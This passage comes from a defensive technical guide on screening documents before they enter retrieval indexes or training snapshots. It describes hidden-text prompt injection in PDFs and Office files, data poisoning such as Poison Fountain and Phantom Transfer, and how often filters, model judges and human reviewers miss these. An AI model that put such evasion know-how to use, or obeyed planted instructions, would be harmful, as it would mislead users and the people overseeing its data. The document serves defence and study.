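2. Verify the signature or hash. If the source doesn't supply one, record a hash on arrival so that staff can detect later changes.
3. Convert the file to plain text.
4. Remove text that a person reading the file would not see.
5. Look for copies and near-copies of items already in the store.
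6. Attach the trust tier and the lineage.
7. Check the content, for example by comparing safety advice with the manual.
8. Admit the item, admit it with limits, quarantine it or refuse it.
9. Log the decision, the reasons and the version of each check.

The decision in step 8 could follow this rule:

```
decide(item):
  if source is unregistered, suspended or has no owner: REFUSE
  if a required signature or hash is missing or wrong:  REFUSE
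  if any check did not finish:                          QUARANTINE
  if hidden text is unusual for this source:            QUARANTINE
  if a content check raised a doubt:                    QUARANTINE
  if tier = 1:                                          ADMIT
  if tier = 2, 3 or 4:                                  ADMIT WITH LIMITS
  otherwise:                                            QUARANTINE
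```

The software stops at the first line that applies. The limits are the tier's permitted uses. The last line covers anything the earlier lines miss, such as an item without a tier. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to grant access only on stated conditions rather than list the reasons to deny it. A mistake in such a rule usually keeps a good document out, and someone soon complains. If the rule only listed reasons for refusal, a mistake could let a bad document in without anyone noticing.

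Step 5 needs more than one method. Hashes find identical copies, and the gateway keeps the one from the most trusted source. This also limits the repetition that swayed models in Schuster and colleagues' experiment. Near-copies are harder to handle. A detector that compares vectors would treat the fan site's altered manual and the original as the same document, because changing a figure barely moves a text's vector, as Patil showed.

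A word-by-word comparison shows what changed. If the altered copy comes from a less trusted source, the gateway keeps the original and reports the difference. If it comes from the manual's own source, it may be a new edition, and the owner has to confirm that before it replaces the old one.

For step 6, *Bounded Provisional Visibility* describes lineage fields for the document, its source and version, the delivery it came in, the chunk's parent, the vector and the version of the embedding model. The design keeps these fields in a separate database from the vectors and assumes an attacker can't alter them. The gateway has to attach them on arrival.

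### Hidden text in files

A person reads a document in Word or a PDF viewer, but the model usually receives text that a converter, called a loader, has extracted from the file. *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text* (Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks that make the two differ. Using 19 hiding techniques on five popular loaders with Word, web and PDF files, the attacks succeeded in 74.4% of 357 scenarios. The attacks also had high success rates against six complete retrieval systems, including Google's NotebookLM and OpenAI Assistants.

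Some of the techniques add invisible text, such as transparent or zero-size letters. Others alter visible text by inserting invisible characters or substituting look-alike letters from another alphabet, so a keyword search for "descale" may fail even though the word looks normal on the page. The researchers' *PhantomText Toolkit* includes a scanner for both kinds of attack, but its documentation lists only techniques of the second kind as detectable, so a company that installed it could still miss transparent text.

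Office files offer many more possibilities, because they store text in numerous places and keep its appearance separate from its content. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, examined ten widely used converters and found 31 places where at least one of them departs from what a reader sees. In 19 of these, a converter passes on text that the reader can't see, and in the other 12 it drops text that the reader can. Converters may also change the order or value of visible content. Li's attacks included these:

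| What a reader sees | What the model receives | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A budget total of $1,000 | 1,000,000 | The spreadsheet displays thousands, but the converter copies the stored number |
| "Maximum safe pressure 80 psi" in the footer | Nothing | The converter reads only the main text |
| "authorized" | "unauthorized" | The letters "un" are in the file but hidden |
| "Contractor indemnifies Client" | "Client indemnifies Contractor" | The slide's text boxes are stored in a different order |

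None of these files contains an instruction that a filter could find. In October 2026, Li tried five attacks on four chat assistants and four coding agents, and the attacks succeeded in 64% of 400 trials. The results depended more on how a product read the file than on which company made the product. Google's Gemini assistant was wrong in every trial, but its coding agent Antigravity was wrong in only 22%, because it often unpacked files and inspected their parts. The four attacks tested on converted text alone misled GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 every time.

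The order of steps 3 and 4 matters because a converter discards the colour, size and position that show whether text was visible. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) tested this by hiding instructions in PDFs. PromptGuard, a classifier from Meta that was given only the extracted text, caught about a quarter of them. A detector that also examined the PDF's structure caught 971 of 973, with 78 false alarms among 1,946 harmless files. The gateway should therefore check for hidden text before or during conversion.

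These were one-page PDFs from a single generator, so the detector may do worse on real files. It also struggled with some methods it hadn't been trained on, such as instructions spelled out by the first letters of words or lines. *PhantomLint* (2025) presents another detector, which caught hidden instructions in all 26 test files, but the researchers had made those files themselves.

A gateway can't simply quarantine every file with hidden text, because many ordinary files contain it. In Li's sample of 2,229 real Office files, 71% of presentations had speaker notes and 7% of Word documents had hidden text. Li's remedy, Prism, works out what a reader would see and passes only that to the model. It restored the reader's view for all five attacks and for 28 other attack files. In a separate mode that checks another converter's output, it flagged 5 of 193 harmless documents (2.6%).

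The first stage of Prism applies the file format's display rules and takes about half a millisecond per document. Where the layout matters, a second stage draws the page with two programs and compares the results, which takes about 12 seconds. By Li's estimates, 21% of Word documents and 99% of presentations need this stage. On one computer, that comes to

10,000 Word documents × 0.21 × 12 s ≈ 7 hours

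10,000 presentations × 0.99 × 12 s ≈ 33 hours

A support department could manage this overnight or over a weekend. But the first stage missed text in letters half a point high, and Li has not tested the second stage on such text. Removing everything invisible also discards useful material, such as speaker notes, which the department can ingest as separate items with their own label if it wants them.

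### A policy, a catalogue and a forum thread

Suppose three items arrive on the same evening. A new edition of the staff returns policy lets employees refund up to €500 without a receipt, up from €50. A supplier's PDF catalogue contains the claim that a pump fits all models, in white text on a white background. A forum thread includes the tip for freeing the water tank and the advice to descale once a year.

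| Step | Staff policy | Supplier's PDF | Forum thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source and owner | Registered; head of customer service | Registered; purchasing manager | Registered; head of online community |
| Integrity | Valid signature | Valid signature | No signature; the gateway records a hash |
| Conversion and hidden text | Nothing hidden | An invisible claim about the pump | The gateway strips invisible characters and hidden page elements |
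| Copies | Near-copy of the current policy, with one new figure | None | Replies quote earlier posts; the gateway keeps each post once |
| Tier | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Content checks | The new figure conflicts with the current policy | The parts table lists only two models | One post contradicts the manual |
| Decision | Quarantine until the owner confirms the figure | Quarantine | Admit most posts with limits; quarantine one |

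The gateway holds the staff policy even though it has the best credentials, because an insider with a valid key could have changed the figure. If the head of customer service confirms the new limit, the gateway admits the policy and withdraws the old edition. The department could skip this confirmation for an edition that changes no figures or rules.

Deleting the white text from the catalogue would keep the false claim out of the index. But an intruder at the supplier may have added the text, or an employee may have forgotten to remove a note from a template. The purchasing manager should find out how the text got there before admitting the rest of the file, and should also check earlier deliveries.

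The gateway splits the forum thread into posts so that one bad post doesn't hold up the others. The water tank tip goes into the index with tier 4's limits. The descaling post contradicts the manual on a point that the manufacturer decides, so it stays out unless a person overrules the check.

### Frozen snapshots for training

Because nobody can delete an item from a finished model, training needs one more check. Training items go through the same nine steps, but the gateway writes them to a holding area. When collection ends, the developer copies the admitted items into an immutable snapshot and signs a list of their hashes. The training program may read only from this snapshot.

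Just before the run, software verifies the signature and recomputes every hash. If an item is missing, altered or absent from the list, the run doesn't start, in line with the NSA's advice to abort training when verification fails. The snapshot must contain the documents and pictures themselves, because linked content can change after the gateway has checked it.

Freezing the data defeats attackers who need to react to something they learn after the freeze. *Sweeping Promptable Spoofs under the DirtyRAG* makes this point about retrieval, where many attacks require the attacker to know a user's question before planting a text to match it. The paper's own attack works without seeing the questions, so a text planted before the freeze could still succeed.

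The size of a web crawl limits which checks a developer can afford. For the 9.7 billion documents in Olmo 3's collection, with 1,000 processors working in parallel, two checks would take

at 1 millisecond each: 9.7 billion × 0.001 s / 1,000 ≈ 2.7 hours

at 12 seconds each: 9.7 billion × 12 s / 1,000 ≈ 3.7 years

A developer can therefore run simple rules on everything but has to reserve slow checks for small, influential collections, such as fine-tuning examples.

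### Tests of the parts

The case for a gateway rests on design principles and tests of individual steps, not on a comparison of attack rates with and without a complete gateway. Of the four corpus-focused defences in the survey by Xu and colleagues, two record or prove where evidence came from, and the other two trace a bad answer back to the passages that led to it. The survey also found no common test for comparing defences fairly.

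Guo and Wei (2026) come closest in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, because they tested the same retrieval system with and without cleaning at ingestion. They built 6,200 web pages in the style of social media, many of them with planted instructions, and measured how often models followed those instructions. One kind of cleaning removed hidden parts of the page, and another removed invisible characters and replaced look-alike letters. The table shows the attack success rates.

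| Where the instruction was | No cleaning | Page cleaning | Character cleaning | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden page elements | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Text positioned off the screen | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Picture descriptions | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| Labels for screen readers | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Invisible characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
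| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

Each method worked only on some hiding places, so a gateway needs both. The last column combines cleaning with a rule that makes the model cite a retrieved passage for every sentence of its answer, so its results can't be credited to cleaning alone. Results were similar on 2,350 pages from real blogs, product documentation and forums, where page cleaning cut the rate from 22.7% to 12.0%. When the researchers adapted their instructions to get past the defences, the rate with page cleaning rose to 15.8%.

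About half of the attacks that still succeeded used visible instructions, which a cleaner would not normally remove. The experiment used fairly small or old models. It also counted only instructions that a model obeyed, so it doesn't show how much cleaning helps against false facts.

### Ways around the gateway

If the gateway is slow, teams will look for another way to get their documents to a model. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection to be easy enough that people use it routinely. The automatic steps needn't take long. In Guo and Wei's test, page cleaning added about 3% to the typical time per question. In one experiment in *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, clean items waited 6.3 seconds when all checks came first. Long delays occur mainly when an item needs a person's decision.

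Removing everyone else's write access protects one index, but a team can build a second index under its own account. An employee can also upload the supplier's PDF straight to a chat assistant, as Li did in the tests. Coding agents add another route because they choose their own tools for opening files. Li therefore suggests letting them use any tool and comparing the text they extract with what a reader would see. The company also needs a list of approved AI services, and its official index has to be good enough that teams don't want their own.

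A live search bypasses the gateway because the agent fetches pages without storing them. The nearest equivalent is a fetching proxy, a program that downloads pages on the agent's behalf. It can refuse blocked sites, strip hidden text, label each page with a tier and log what the agent read. If the agent saves a note about a page to its memory, the note should pass through the gateway like any other item, with the page's tier attached.

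The proxy has to work while the user waits, so it can't leave a doubtful page for a person to review. Guo and Wei's cleaning would probably be fast enough, as it added 31 milliseconds to a typical answer that took about a second. But the cleaning would still let through a page that visibly recommends descaling once a year. If the search runs on the model provider's servers, the pages don't pass through the company's proxy, and the company depends on whatever filtering the provider does.

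### One gateway or many

A single gateway is also a single point of failure. If it breaks down, the chatbot can keep answering from the existing index, but new documents have to wait, which is a serious problem when one of them is a safety recall. The company should therefore have a spare gateway with the same checks, because an attacker would choose an emergency route that lacked them.

A break-in at the gateway would be worse than an outage, because an intruder with the gateway's password could write to every store. Running the small program that holds the password separately from the rest of the gateway reduces this risk, as does requiring two people to approve any change to the rules. The logs belong on a separate system where the gateway can add entries but not erase them, so that staff can find what data the intruder let in.

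The alternative is to write one set of rules and let each team enforce them at its own store. Saltzer and Schroeder give an argument for this when they advise designers to share as little machinery as possible among all users, because a shared part has to satisfy everyone. A faulty local gate also exposes only one store. Suppose the company has 12 stores, and any gate, central or local, has a 5% chance of a serious fault:

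| | Chance that at least one store is exposed | Stores exposed on average |
|---|---|---|
| One central gateway | 5% | 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 |
| Twelve independent local gates | 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46% | 12 × 0.05 = 0.6 |

Centralising doesn't reduce exposure by itself, because the average number of exposed stores is the same. It helps if one specialised team maintains its gateway better than 12 busy teams would maintain theirs. If that lowers the chance of a fault to 2%, the average falls to 0.24 stores. Local gateways also tend to become inconsistent as teams postpone updates or switch off checks that annoy them, and an attacker can look for the weakest one.

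A company can combine the two by letting teams convert and examine their own files, since they know which hidden notes or odd formats are normal. The central gateway then confirms that all the results are present and signs an admission record, which every store requires before accepting the item. Teams can add stricter checks but can't skip the common ones. The gateway relies on the results that teams send, so the central team should rerun the checks on a random sample. A company with only one store can leave out this extra layer and run a single gate.

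## Reviewing content before it is admitted

The gateway ensures that every item gets a content check, but different checks detect different faults. The forum post "descale once a year" is short, fluent and polite, so a check of the text alone is unlikely to stop it. The table lists six kinds of review, from the cheapest to the most expensive.

| Review | What it examines | A fault it can catch | A fault it can miss |
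|---|---|---|---|
| Format rules | Length, symbols, punctuation, repetition | A page of random characters | Any false sentence in a normal layout |
| Perplexity | How predictable the words are | Gibberish after a trigger | A fluent false sentence |
| Learned quality classifier | Resemblance to pages rated as good | Spam | A false claim in well-written documentation |
| Screening by a language model | Meaning, as far as the model understands it | A planted instruction | A false detail about one company's product |
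| Comparison with known facts | Agreement with a reference | A changed descaling interval | Anything the reference doesn't cover |
| Human reading | Whatever the reader knows and notices | A subtle error in the reader's own field | A rare fault among many harmless items |

### Fluency and quality scores

To calculate perplexity, the measure of how hard a text is to predict, software takes the probabilities p₁ to pₙ that a language model gave to the text's actual tokens:

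perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

For four tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perplexity filter discards texts above a chosen limit.

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) argued that such a filter might detect planted gibberish, but that text planted to change a model's beliefs would probably get past most filters. Later tests support the second point. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), the researchers poisoned exam-style questions from the MMLU benchmark and set the filter's limit so that it discarded at most 5% of the clean questions. The filter caught 2.8% of the poisoned questions, fewer than discarding 5% at random would have caught. The poisoned questions were more predictable than the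 clean ones, as was the planted text in the Reddit experiment.

Another filter runs after training has begun and discards the examples that the model still predicts badly, on the theory that the model learns ordinary examples first. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), discarding half of the data this way removed 48% of the poisoned examples, about as many as discarding half at random would have removed. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, the model predicted the poisoned examples better than nearly all the clean ones. A developer could reverse the filter to catch that attack, but would have to know in advance to expect that kind of attack.

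A learned quality classifier is a model that developers train to score pages, for example by educational value. A clearly written page that gives the wrong descaling interval can score well because the classifier has no record of the right one.

### What the filters did with Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain is a web service that generates faulty text and code for AI crawlers. Website owners who oppose AI companies' data collection can set their servers to forward crawlers' requests to the service, which generates a new document for each one. According to Futurism, a source told The Register that the project's members work for major American AI companies.

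Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, collected 2,000 of the service's responses in August 2026. Three annotators read a sample of 322 and found defects in 219 (68%). The defects were false facts, references to programming functions that don't exist, misuse of real functions, and broken logic. One text reported on a baseball team that doesn't exist. One program had two branches swapped, so it wrote an empty value whenever there was something to save.

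The researchers ran Poison Fountain's code through the filters published with StarCoder2, a code model. The filters passed 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered source files from GitHub. Nearly all the faulty code was syntactically valid. Among the audited programs, 66.5% were defective before filtering and 65.2% afterwards. StarCoder2's developers took code from public repositories, so the result applies only if somebody uploads Poison Fountain's code to one.

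The researchers ran the text through three published pipelines that prepare web pages for training. The table shows how much of each kind of text passed.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

In the first row, two of the pipelines remove most of the poison, but the second row suggests that they do not recognise most of it as poison. Most of Poison Fountain's text is written as technical documentation, and 97% of the Poison Fountain texts removed were caught by a rule that most words must contain a letter. The same rule removed genuine documentation, which is also full of numbers and symbols. No pipeline removed a text because it was wrong. Many of the unfiltered web pages were removed, mainly because only 28% of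 them were in English.

Poison Fountain's faulty text scored better than genuine web text on both fluency and quality. Its median perplexity was 31, against 42 for text that FineWeb's makers had already accepted. DCLM-baseline's quality classifier, applied directly, rated 42.6% of the faulty text as good enough to keep, but only 11.2% of genuine English web pages.

Layout made a large difference for another kind of tool, the crawler tarpit, which traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. The researchers copied one tarpit's layout and filled it with nonsense from a program that picks each word based on the words just before it, so short stretches read plausibly. FineWeb's pipeline kept 91.9% of these pages when the paragraphs ended with a full stop and 16.4% when they didn't.

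Very little of this material has turned up in training data so far. In six monthly crawls from January to June 2026, Common Crawl saved 14 documents from Poison Fountain's own feed. That count leaves out copies served by websites that the researchers didn't know about. FineWeb's released dataset ends with a crawl from June 2025, before Poison Fountain appeared. The researchers searched more than 443 million of its documents for pages from a tarpit called Nepenthes and found one. The page mentions "the Red Sox against the Dutch", and FineWeb's language filter classified it as English with 98.5% confidence.

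They did not train a model on any of the output, so the study does not show whether the documents that passed the filters would harm one. Fourteen documents is also far below the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed, and Poison Fountain's errors differ from one document to the next rather than training a model towards a single behaviour. More worryingly, the researchers also took three published attacks known to change models' behaviour and put the poisoned documents and their clean originals through the same filters. The pass rates for the poisoned and clean versions never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points.

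### Screening by a language model

A language model can read for meaning, so it should notice faults that a count of symbols can't. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues gave six models the same written criteria as their human annotators and compared the results using kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

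The best model, Kimi-K2, gave the same verdict as the humans on 80% of the documents. But the humans called 68.0% of the documents defective and the model 59.6%, so they would have agreed often even if both had guessed at those rates:

chance agreement = 0.680 × 0.596 + 0.320 × 0.404 ≈ 0.53

kappa = (0.80 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) ≈ 0.57

The other models scored between 0.16 and 0.56, while the human annotators scored 0.92 when compared with each other. Three models came close to the humans' overall defect rate but flagged partly different documents, so comparing only the totals would have overrated them. The models did worst on broken logic and misused functions, which a reader can find only by following the whole document. None of the six is among today's strongest models, which may well do better.

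Models are much better at finding planted instructions. Karunanidhi compared ten screening set-ups for an agent's memory, including these:

| Screening | Planted instructions caught | False alarms on harmless text with suspicious words | False alarms on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple keyword rules | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| A small classifier (ProtectAI DeBERTa v2) | 66.0% | 42.8% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 67.2% | 4.1% | 0.4% |
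| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 93.2% | 3.5% | 0% |
| Rules, then Claude Haiku 4.5 (Aegis) | 83.2% | 3.5% | 0.1% |

The third column comes from harmless sentences that contain words typical of attacks. A line in the manual such as "ignore the previous reading and restart the machine" might set off the small classifier. Karunanidhi's test with 360 false exchanges also showed that a screen can catch most planted instructions and still let every plain falsehood through.

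Content review can also miss poisoned fine-tuning data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1-mini review training examples. It flagged every example with a visible trigger word and 6% of the rest. The researchers then tested it on examples written by another model that had been told to favour a certain subject, with every recognisable reference to the subject removed. GPT-5.1-mini flagged less than 6% of these, even when told exactly how the attack worked and what the subject was. It had flagged 7.8% of an entirely clean dataset.

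In the main version of that attack, the attacker supplied every example in the dataset, and the effect depended on the share of examples that were poisoned rather than the number of examples. Refusing to fine-tune on a dataset from an unknown supplier therefore protects a company better than accepting the dataset and having a model review it.

Data from a crowd of contributors needs some screening, since no single supplier can vouch for it. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language model on such data. Most configurations detected none of the poisoned examples, because these looked like ordinary questions and answers about the subject.

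Screening uploads to a retrieval corpus can fail in the same way. In *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (2026), a model that judged whether new documents were plausible admitted 96.3% of the planted ones. It admitted only 14.8% of versions without specific details, so it seems to have treated detail as a sign of truth. A stronger model would probably detect more falsehoods about matters of public knowledge, but it still couldn't check a claim about how often to descale a machine released last week unless the gateway gave it the manual.

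### Comparison with known facts

When a reference is available, the check can test whether a claim matches it instead of judging whether the claim sounds plausible. Patil's comparison of figures across tax publications works this way. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data poisoning*, Alber and colleagues compared medical text with a knowledge graph, a database of relationships such as which drug treats which disease, and caught 91.9% of the harmful content. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives the check's precision, the share of flagged content that was harmful, as 81.3%. Alber and colleagues checked text written by models. Precision would be lower for documents being considered for a store, because harmful content would be rarer among them.

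Checking content against an incomplete reference list causes false alarms. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues built a list of genuine programming names from half of a large code collection and used it to look for invented names in the other half. This check flagged 61.5% of the genuine names in the second half as invented because they hadn't appeared in the first.

The gateway should therefore hold back only content that contradicts the reference, as it did with the forum thread, and not content that the reference doesn't cover.

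### A hundred poisoned items in a million

People can't read a whole training store, so they mostly read what software has flagged. But when poisoned items are rare, even an accurate filter flags far more harmless items than poisoned ones.

Suppose a million items arrive and 100 of them are poisoned. A filter catches 95% of the poisoned items and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others:

real alerts = 0.95 × 100 = 95

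false alarms = 0.01 × 999,900 ≈ 9,999

share of alerts that are real = 95 / 10,094 ≈ 0.9%

One reviewer who checks 200 alerts a day would need about 50 working days to get through them, and would find a poisoned item roughly every half day. The false alarm rate matters much more here than the detection rate. Raising detection from 95% to 100% adds only five alerts, but a change in the false alarm rate can add or remove thousands:

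| Poison caught | False alarm rate | Alerts | Share that are real | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6% | 60,094 | 0.2% | 300 |
| 95% | 1% | 10,094 | 0.9% | 50 |
| 95% | 0.1% | 1,095 | 8.7% | 5 |
| 95% | 0.01% | 195 | 49% | 1 |

The first row uses the rates that Draganov and colleagues measured for examples with a visible trigger. The third uses the false alarm rate of Karunanidhi's full pipeline on ordinary text. That rate comes from one false alarm among 750 documents, so the true rate could easily be several times higher. A company would have to test the filter on tens of thousands of clean documents to confirm the rate in the last row.

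The company should run that test on its own documents, because a filter tuned on web pages may behave differently on parts catalogues. *TraceGuard* (2026) tested a filter for captioned pictures on datasets with no planted examples, where everything it removed was a false alarm. The filter combines several signals, and even examples on which they agreed were sometimes harmless.

### Cutting the number of alerts

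The fastest checks should run first. In Karunanidhi's tests, simple rules took tens of microseconds per item and small classifiers took about 200 milliseconds. At those speeds, one computer would check a million items in a minute or two with the rules and in about 56 hours with a classifier. Aegis therefore runs its rules on everything and calls a language model mainly for items that come from an untrusted source, that several agents will share, or that a rule has already flagged.

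Trust tiers show where to spend the slower checks. For the deep-research agents that Zhang and colleagues studied, having a model screen every retrieved page would have increased the number of model calls by 33–61%, compared with 7–11% for user-generated pages alone. The same applies to alerts. Suppose 600,000 of the million items come from tiers 1 and 2, where the gateway relies on approvals, signatures and comparison with the previous delivery. Only the remaining 400,000 go through the filter, and if all the poison is among them, the number of alerts falls to

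0.95 × 100 + 0.01 × 399,900 ≈ 4,094

or about 20 working days. If the poison came from a supplier instead, this filter would never see it.

The department can save more time by refusing flagged tier 4 items without having anyone read them. Say 300,000 of the items are forum posts and the like, with 80 of the poisoned items among them, and 100,000 come from moderated sources in tier 3, with the other 20. Reviewers then read only the tier 3 alerts:

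0.95 × 20 + 0.01 × 99,980 ≈ 1,019

which takes about five days. The price is roughly 3,000 harmless posts, or 1% of the tier 4 items. That's acceptable for most posts but not for the only one that explains how to free the water tank, so staff might still read flagged posts on subjects that the manual doesn't cover.

Graf and colleagues suggest two ways to find the web pages that most need closer review. Developers can flag pages that contain a form anyone can use without an account. They can also compare successive crawls and flag pages where users have added text.

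Reading a random sample of the alerts can reveal an attack long before anyone has read them all. In the original example, the chance that 300 alerts include at least one real one is

1 − (1 − 0.0094)³⁰⁰ ≈ 94%

and reading them takes a day and a half. Sampling works better here than it does on an unfiltered store because the filter has concentrated the poison from one item in 10,000 to about one in 106. Once a reviewer has found a poisoned item, the source owner can suspend the source and check everything else that came from it.

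Searching for the same wording is less reliable because the Poison Fountain service writes a new text for each request. None of the defects that the annotators confirmed in its output appeared a second time among the 2,000 documents. Staff would have to trace the documents through the record of where the crawler found them.

### What reviewers miss

These calculations assume that reviewers recognise a poisoned item when they see one. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) tested this by having ten annotators with experience of language research rate 600 documents. A document counted as flagged if its combined rating was suspicious enough. The annotators flagged 56.7% of the texts made with Zou and colleagues' method, but only 14.7% of those made with a newer method that produces more natural prose.

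Three-quarters of the documents in that test were planted. In real review work nearly all items are harmless, and people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that people searching simulated baggage missed four times as many targets when targets appeared in 1% of the bags as when they appeared in 50%. A reviewer reading the 10,094 alerts would face almost exactly that 1% rate.

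Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 breast X-rays that showed cancer and 50 that didn't to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 in a session where half the cases were positive. The hospital's staff had missed a much larger share of the cancers during normal screening than the six radiologists did in that session. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites the study for a miss rate as high as 30% among radiologists.

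If document reviewers also missed 30%, they would let through about 28 of the 95 poisoned items the filter had caught. Together with the five the filter missed, about a third of the poisoned items would enter the store. Searching a picture differs from reading a text, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

The effect is hard to overcome. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of experiments that tried seven remedies, including making people slow down and having two people search together. The only one that helped was mixing in short bursts of work with many targets and telling people how they had done, but it also led to more false alarms.

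Another possible remedy is to plant test cases among the real ones, which *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* investigates. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that this was no better at catching targets than having a second person screen each case. But a second reader doubles the work, so the support department might reserve second readers for safety alerts. A few planted test items are still worthwhile, because without them the department does not know how many faults its reviewers miss. The gateway must keep these items out of the index.

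Reviewers also need the right knowledge. He recommends that a competent person check safety-critical values against the governing document, since the system in that study worded its wrong answers as confidently as its right ones. For the coffee machine, that person would be a technical writer. The gateway can help any reviewer by showing the manual's passage next to the flagged post, because someone who has never descaled the machine would see nothing odd about doing it once a year.

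## Quarantine, deadlines and removal

Reviewers may need days to reach a flagged item, and automatic checks can also fall behind when many items arrive at once. If the gateway keeps all unchecked items out of the index in the meantime, the chatbot answers customers from older documents, but if the gateway lets them in, the chatbot may repeat a false claim.

### Four admission policies

*Bounded Provisional Visibility* compares four ways of handling unchecked items. The table applies them to two forum posts that arrive at 14:00, when the checks are running 40 minutes late. One post gives the wrong descaling interval, and the other explains how to free the water tank. Under the last policy, the software hides any item that the checks haven't approved within ten minutes, and hiding takes one second.

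| Policy | When a search can return the false post | When a search can return the tip |
|---|---|---|
| Admit at once, without checks | From 14:00 until someone notices it | From 14:00 |
| Verify first | Never | From 14:40 |
| Admit while verifying | 14:00 to 14:40 | From 14:00 |
| Admit with a deadline | 14:00 to 14:10:01 | 14:00 to 14:10:01, and again from 14:40 |

These times apply if the checks classify both posts correctly. A connector that writes straight to the index follows the first policy, while the gateway follows the second because it quarantines any item whose checks haven't finished.

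### How the deadline works

A new item starts as provisional, meaning searches can return it on the same terms as older items. If the checks approve it in time, it becomes trusted. Approval requires a good result on both the source and the content, and a strong result on one can't make up for a weak result on the other. If the checks reject it, searches stop returning it.

If the deadline passes before an item is approved, the software hides the item. A late approval still makes it trusted, but a hidden item can't become provisional again, so each item gets only one unchecked period. An approval takes effect when the software records it. If the deadline is 14:10:00 and a check finishes at 14:09:59 but is recorded at 14:10:02, the item disappears briefly and then returns.

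Unvetted exposure is the time during which a search can return an item that the checks haven't approved. The design limits it to

unvetted exposure ≤ visibility deadline + delay in hiding

For the false forum post, that is ten minutes and one second, however late the checks are running.

The limit holds only if the timer runs separately from the checks. If the instruction to hide the post waited in the same queue as the unchecked posts, the post would stay visible until about 14:40. The researchers simulated a backlog 50 times as long as the deadline. Unvetted content stayed exposed for about the length of the deadline with a separate timer, and for 50 times that length with a shared queue.

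Hiding also has to be quick. In the main design, the software changes a flag in a small separate database, and every search checks that flag before returning a result. The researchers also tried storing the flag in the vector database itself. At that database's looser consistency settings, expired items typically remained retrievable for about 0.3 seconds, and for roughly 0.4 seconds or more in the slowest 5% of cases. This delay matters if the deadline is one second but not if it is ten minutes.

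### What the deadline achieved

The researchers tested the policies on 600 posts from old internet discussion groups, to which they added passages written to match certain questions. The deadline was one second, and the simulated checks never made a mistake. When the checks ran late, searches returned planted passages this often (median of five runs):

| Policy | Planted passages returned |
|---|---|
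| Admit at once | 49 |
| Verify first | 0 |
| Admit while verifying | 34 |
| Admit with a deadline | 7 |

When the checks kept up, the last two policies each let three planted passages through, because the checks finished before the deadline. When the checks ran late, a longer deadline let more through, with 1 at 0.15 seconds and 14 at two seconds.

Verifying first kept out all the planted passages but made clean items wait 6.3 seconds when the checks ran late. With the deadline, clean items appeared within 3 milliseconds, but in every run all six disappeared because the deadline passed before the checks reached them. Five came back after a typical gap of 5.3 seconds, and the sixth was still missing when the measurement ended. Publishing early therefore made a typical clean item visible for about one second of the 6.3 it would otherwise have waited. The deadline policy is more useful when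 the checks fall behind only occasionally.

The deadline does not protect against a wrong approval. When the researchers made the checks approve one, two or three planted passages, the count rose from 7 to 9, 13 and 15 respectively. They also tried a real detector, which caught 125 of 128 passages of the kind it was built for but only 4 of 64 of another kind. Every planted passage it approved was still visible when the test ended.

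These were small tests on one machine, and they measured what the search returned, not whether a model repeated it. They also don't cover attackers who exploit the deadline. An attacker could post a slightly different version of a false claim every ten minutes, each with its own provisional period, or flood the forum so that the checks fall behind and honest posts disappear.

For the support department, a forum tip that appears 40 minutes late does no harm, so verifying first is the better policy. Provisional visibility suits news that quickly loses its value, such as a notice that the repair hotline is down. It doesn't suit a safety recall, which must not disappear after ten minutes. The source owner should check a recall at once, before anything else in the queue.

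### Snapshots that wait for corrections

A delay can also protect training data taken from Wikipedia. Frontrunning works because Wikipedia is copied at a predictable time, so a false sentence has to survive only for a few minutes around then. Carlini and colleagues worked out the effects of two kinds of delay.

Wikimedia could copy the articles in random order over 24 hours. An attacker would then no longer know when to make the edit. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism, so the chance that the copy catches a bad edit is

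2.5 hours / 24 hours ≈ 10%

This isn't directly comparable with the 6.5% for a well-timed edit under the existing system, which was a deliberately cautious estimate.

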